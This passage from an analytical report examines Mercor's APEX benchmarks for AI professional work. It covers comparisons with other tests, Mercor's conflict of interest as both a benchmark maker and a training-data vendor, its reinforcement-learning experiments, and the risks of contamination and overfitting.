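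One group of accountants scored 37% on the easier tasks, while another scored nearly 99% on the harder ones. Seniority probably explains part of the gap, if the second group resembled the benchmark's contributors, who had a median of 11 years' experience. Time and motivation may explain more, since experts checking an answer key have every reason to be thorough. There is therefore no single figure for human performance on these tasks. The October study is good evidence that models beat less experienced accountants at tightly defined work with files, but little evidence of how they compare with careful senior ones.

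### Two other tests

Unlike APEX, OpenAI's GDPval includes a human baseline in its score. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. *Expert Parity Trajectory*, a set of notes on the 2025 results, puts Claude Opus 4.1 first with 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 38.8%.

 

APEX-v1.0 ranked those two models in the opposite order, with GPT-5 about nine points ahead. The most likely reason is that GDPval's experts judge the whole deliverable, including how it looks, while APEX checks a text reply for particular facts. A badly organised answer can still meet a list of criteria, and experts comparing two documents can miss a wrong number in the better-looking one.

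GDPval tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and models did worse on longer tasks. They won or tied roughly half of the comparisons on tasks of under two hours, but only 25% to 37% on those of eight hours or more. These results are from October 2025. Scores on other benchmarks have risen a lot since then, so the best models have probably passed 50% by now.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, gets closer to real projects. Its tasks come from work that professionals had already completed, much of which had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, from manufacturing to law, and agents work on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. A typical task has a basic requirement, such as a collision-free path for a machine tool, and an agent that fails it gets zero for the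 task, however good the rest of its work is.

Ordinary code does most of the grading, which removes much of the doubt about LM judges. But every task then needs an output that code can check, so the open-ended advice that consultants and lawyers sell is hard to include. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can only be graded by asking a model whether the result looks right.

In June 2026, the best agent fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard with 45.9%. Part of that rise comes from the revision, which cut the public set to 122 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 42.6% on version 1.1 but scored 34.2% on Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the earlier version.

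Gemini 4 Carbon also leads APEX-Agents, where it completes 84.2% of tasks. The amount of professional work it finishes differs greatly between the two benchmarks. Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the tasks, since an APEX-Agents task takes a professional an hour or two, and many of the Berkeley projects took days.

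## APEX as marketing and as a product

Mercor makes money from companies whose models it ranks. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a news summary on Slashdot, and both compete for the top of the APEX leaderboards. Mercor also sells training tasks that resemble the ones in its tests. Its catalogue, *Off-the-shelf data*, advertises "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs".

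Foody said in an interview when APEX launched that "it's ultimately the same data type for both evaluation and training." A prompt with source documents and a rubric can test a finished model, and it can also help train a model still in development if the training software rewards answers that meet more criteria.

The leaderboards also serve as advertising for Mercor's data. The FAQ below the APEX-1 leaderboard offers off-the-shelf data "built by the same expert network", with more than 50,000 tasks across over 30 fields and samples available the same day. One dataset, called APEX Agents like the benchmark, has 2,620 tasks. About three-quarters of them are in finance, consulting and law, which are roughly the benchmark's three fields.

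Mercor also sells sets named after other organisations' tests, including OpenAI's GDPval and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It runs both benchmarks and publishes models' scores on them, so the conflict of interest extends beyond APEX.

Mercor benefits from low scores because they suggest that labs need more data. It benefits again if scores rise after labs train on the data it sells. It might also be tempted to score large customers' models leniently. There is no public evidence that it has, and Artificial Analysis got a similar result when it ran June's leading model on its own version of APEX-Agents. A more likely problem is that the leaderboards don't show which labs trained their models on Mercor's data, so a reader comparing two models can't tell whether one is better in general or has just been trained more on this kind of task.

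### The training experiments

Two days after launching APEX-Agents, Mercor used the benchmark to show that training on its data improved models. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that Applied Compute had trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on 874 of Mercor's tasks. The model's Pass@1 nearly doubled from 3.8%, or about 18 of the benchmark's 480 tasks, a gain of fewer than 20 tasks.

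A larger run in February used almost 2,000 tasks and the newer GLM-4.7. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model, Applied Compute: Small, ranked first in corporate law with a Pass@1 of 26.6%. By mean score, it ranked fourth overall and GLM-4.7 ranked 17th.

Applied Compute kept its training software private. In September Mercor repeated the exercise with SkyRL, an open-source alternative, and described it much more fully in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). Mercor trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 1,928 off-the-shelf tasks that had the same format as the benchmark's but shared none of its prompts or worlds.

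The method was reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A model attempted each task 16 times in a simulated office, and graders scored each attempt. The training software then adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The larger model's Pass@1 on the 480 original APEX-Agents tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of about 54 tasks. The smaller model also gained between 10 and 12 points, enough to overtake Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The smaller model improved most in law, and the larger one in consulting.

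Mercor concluded that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training helped, but Mercor reports no runs on another vendor's tasks or on cheaper ones, so the experiment doesn't show that Mercor's tasks were especially good to train on.

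The team also chose its training settings by comparing scores on the benchmark's own 480 tasks. This probably inflates the final score a little, since the chosen settings may have done well on those tasks partly by chance. The effect should be small, because the team averaged three runs for each setting and treated differences within about a point as ties.

### Useful skills or the test

The models may have learned skills that would help in a real office. They may also have learned to do well on this particular test, by getting used to Mercor's simulated offices, the way its experts write questions and the kinds of answers its judges score highly.

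Higher scores on APEX-Agents don't show which of these explanations is correct, even though the models never trained on its tasks. Surge AI, which competes with Mercor, makes the general argument that test tasks from the same source as the training tasks share their quirks, so a model that has learned to exploit those quirks will do well on both. It recommends testing on benchmarks from other sources.

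Mercor did this with Applied Compute: Small. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, compared it with GLM-4.7 on three other tests:

| Benchmark | GLM-4.7 | Applied Compute: Small |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins and ties against professionals) | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathlon (tasks across 32 software applications) | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| APEX (mean score) | 52.5% | 58.2% |

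The first two results are more persuasive because Mercor didn't write those benchmarks, although the GDPval figures come from a single run. The APEX gains were concentrated in medicine and law, and the banking score fell slightly, which is strange for a model trained on law, consulting and corporate finance.

Robinson thinks the medical gain came from better working habits. In one case, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without specifying biopsies and left out some veins that needed scanning, while the trained model included these details and got full marks. The added details may well be better medicine, but APEX rubrics also reward extra detail in general and rarely penalise it. The trained model's final answers on APEX-Agents were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's, partly because GLM-4.7 sometimes gave up with a short apology. If the trained model also wrote more on the medical cases,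 length alone could have earned it some marks.

The Qwen models passed two similar checks. They kept most of their gain on APEX-Agents when Mercor replaced the software connecting them to their files with a quite different program. Their scores on Terminal-Bench also rose, especially the smaller model's. Their scores on two exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

These results suggest that the models learned something general, probably about handling files and code. Applied Compute: Small ran code in 98% of its attempts at APEX-Agents tasks, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7, and it got stuck in loops less often. Both would help with almost any office task on a computer. There is much less evidence that the models learned a lawyer's or banker's judgment, which a better score on command-line tasks can't show.

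Hedging may account for part of the gain. Mercor published the Qwen results, which used the original tasks, on 1 September. A week later Bennett and colleagues released version 1.1, which no longer rewards hedging. If the judge used in training did reward it, training would have encouraged the model to hedge.

Several tests would help to settle the matter:

- Mercor could run the Qwen models on version 1.1, before and after training. If most of the gain disappeared, hedging would be the likely cause.
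- Professionals could compare work by the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which, using tasks from another source and answers of similar length.
- A third copy of each model could train on the same number of unrelated office tasks. If it improved as much on APEX-Agents, practice with the tools would explain the gain better than Mercor's expertise.

Surge AI trained a Qwen model on its simulated office tasks, and the model gained 17.3 points on unseen tasks from the same collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The gain shrank as the tests became less like the training data. Training on Mercor's data probably has a similar effect.

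Outsiders can run the first two tests, because Mercor has published the trained Qwen models and records of their attempts. It has not released the 1,928 training tasks, so only customers can repeat the training.

### Public and private test data

Mercor's main safeguard for APEX-1 is the held-out set. Mercor has also published its grading code and 100 sample cases, so anyone can see how the test works and try a model on the samples. But only Mercor can run the held-out cases, so outsiders have to trust the leaderboard. Keeping those cases private also doesn't stop a lab from buying similar tasks written by the same network of experts.

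APEX-Agents has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Introducing APEX-Agents* announced that Mercor had released the whole benchmark and the software for running it (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026). The download includes the rubrics and the experts' own answers, which Mercor calls gold outputs. This lets anyone check a score, but it also makes the answers available to people training models. Turning off web search during the test doesn't help if a model has already been trained on them.

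Mercor's terms forbid training on the tasks, and users must share their contact details before downloading them. The same conditions apply to the 240 revised tasks in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. They should deter a careful lab, but they can't prevent copies from spreading. The training ban is also hard to reconcile with the original release's CC-BY licence, which normally allows any use that credits the source.

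Mercor contradicts itself on its APEX-Agents page. It describes the entire dataset as open source, but writes in an FAQ further down that "the full task set stays private". The same wording appears on the APEX-1 page, where it is true, so someone probably copied it from there. A reader who believed the FAQ would think APEX-Agents was much better protected than it is.

The rise in scores during 2026 is harder to interpret because the answers are public. The leading Pass@1 on the original tasks doubled between January and June, and models trained in those months could have accidentally learned the answers. Nobody has shown that this happened. Mercor could check by testing the same models on new tasks that it has neither published nor sold.

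### Press coverage and outside use

Most press coverage repeated Mercor's findings. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025), in Fortune, put APEX "at the center" of Mercor's system for measuring and improving models. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills.'* (Angelo, 2026), also in Fortune, repeated GPT-5's scores and Mercor's view that a model scoring 60% could still change professional work, for example by drafting a competitor analysis for a consultant. Neither article treats Mercor's two roles as a conflict of interest.

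Foody discussed APEX-Agents with TechCrunch, and TechInformed drew on that interview in its own report. Built In's *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents* called the results "a sobering reality check" on the idea of AI coworkers. Its headline included the qualifier "for Now", and scores rose quickly over the following months.

Outside criticism seems scarce, and the most substantial piece is fairly friendly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI, alongside GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. They also liked that duplicate files and unrelated projects get in the agent's way in APEX-Agents, though they couldn't say how realistic this clutter was.

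Brand and Burnham's main doubts were about the choice of tasks and the tools. Mercor had revised tasks to make them harder for models, and Brand and Burnham were unsure how far this had made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. They also suspected that the 79 specialised tools made the test underestimate models, since many merely wrapped standard Python software that models could already use.

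Mercor's September experiment suggests they were right about the tools. Before training the Qwen models, the team found that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and that the PDF reader garbled tables with several columns. Fixing such faults and making other changes, such as reminding the model to finish before it ran out of space, raised the untrained smaller model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%. Some of the low scores in January may therefore have reflected faulty software as well as weak models.

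Brand and Burnham didn't discuss Mercor's sales of training data. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, described the connection between APEX and those sales as a business strategy. It wrote in *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking* that Mercor was building a product that "measures, and eventually trains, AI" on the work its customers care about.

Epoch AI lists APEX-Agents among its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, but the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as an additional test, not one of the nine in its main index. That index gives a quarter of its weight to knowledge work, which it measures with three other benchmarks.

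Developers also refer to APEX-Agents. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists APEX-Agents scores for models from Google, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including 33.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technical report for *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model built for long professional tasks, cites the APEX-Agents paper as an example of tests that judge what an agent has done in a simulated workplace. Outsiders seem to have used the original APEX less, perhaps because only Mercor can run the full test.

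### Funding, enterprise customers and rivals

Mercor raised $350 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion, and $750 million in November 2026 at $20 billion. Riley names Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom among the investors in the second round. There is no good evidence that APEX led to either deal. Mercor's revenue was growing quickly, and most of it came from work for the leading labs.

The new money is meant to help Mercor sell evaluation and training to ordinary companies. Mercor builds each customer a private benchmark around the company's own work and uses the results to decide what further training a model needs. Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other co-chief executive, argues that high marks on a public test don't guarantee that a model can cope with the "systems, policies and edge cases" of a particular business. This is a fair criticism of tests like APEX, and it also gives companies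 a good reason to buy Mercor's private benchmarks.

Foody describes a common strategy in the industry, in which a company builds public evaluations, trains a model to cut costs and then trains models for its customers. APEX-Agents and the Qwen experiment fit the first two steps. Private benchmarks involve the same conflict of interest, since Mercor would measure a customer's problem and then sell the training meant to fix it. But the customer, unlike a reader of a public leaderboard, can see whether the trained model does better in its own business.

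Rivals use similar methods. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduced Surge AI's simulation of a customer support department, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and the like. Leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when they had to meet every criterion. Surge AI then trained GLM 4.6, the model from Mercor's first experiment. The paper reports that the model's pass rate on unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, nearly the same gain as Mercor's larger Qwen model made.

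Scale AI, another data vendor, helped develop the Remote Labor Index. Mercor now runs a Scale AI test of how well models understand code, as well as RedlineBench, a contract negotiation test from the data company micro1 and the law firm Crosby. Readers can use several vendors' benchmarks as a rough check on one another. A model that had mostly learned one vendor's style of task should do noticeably worse on the others, unless its developer had also bought practice data for those.
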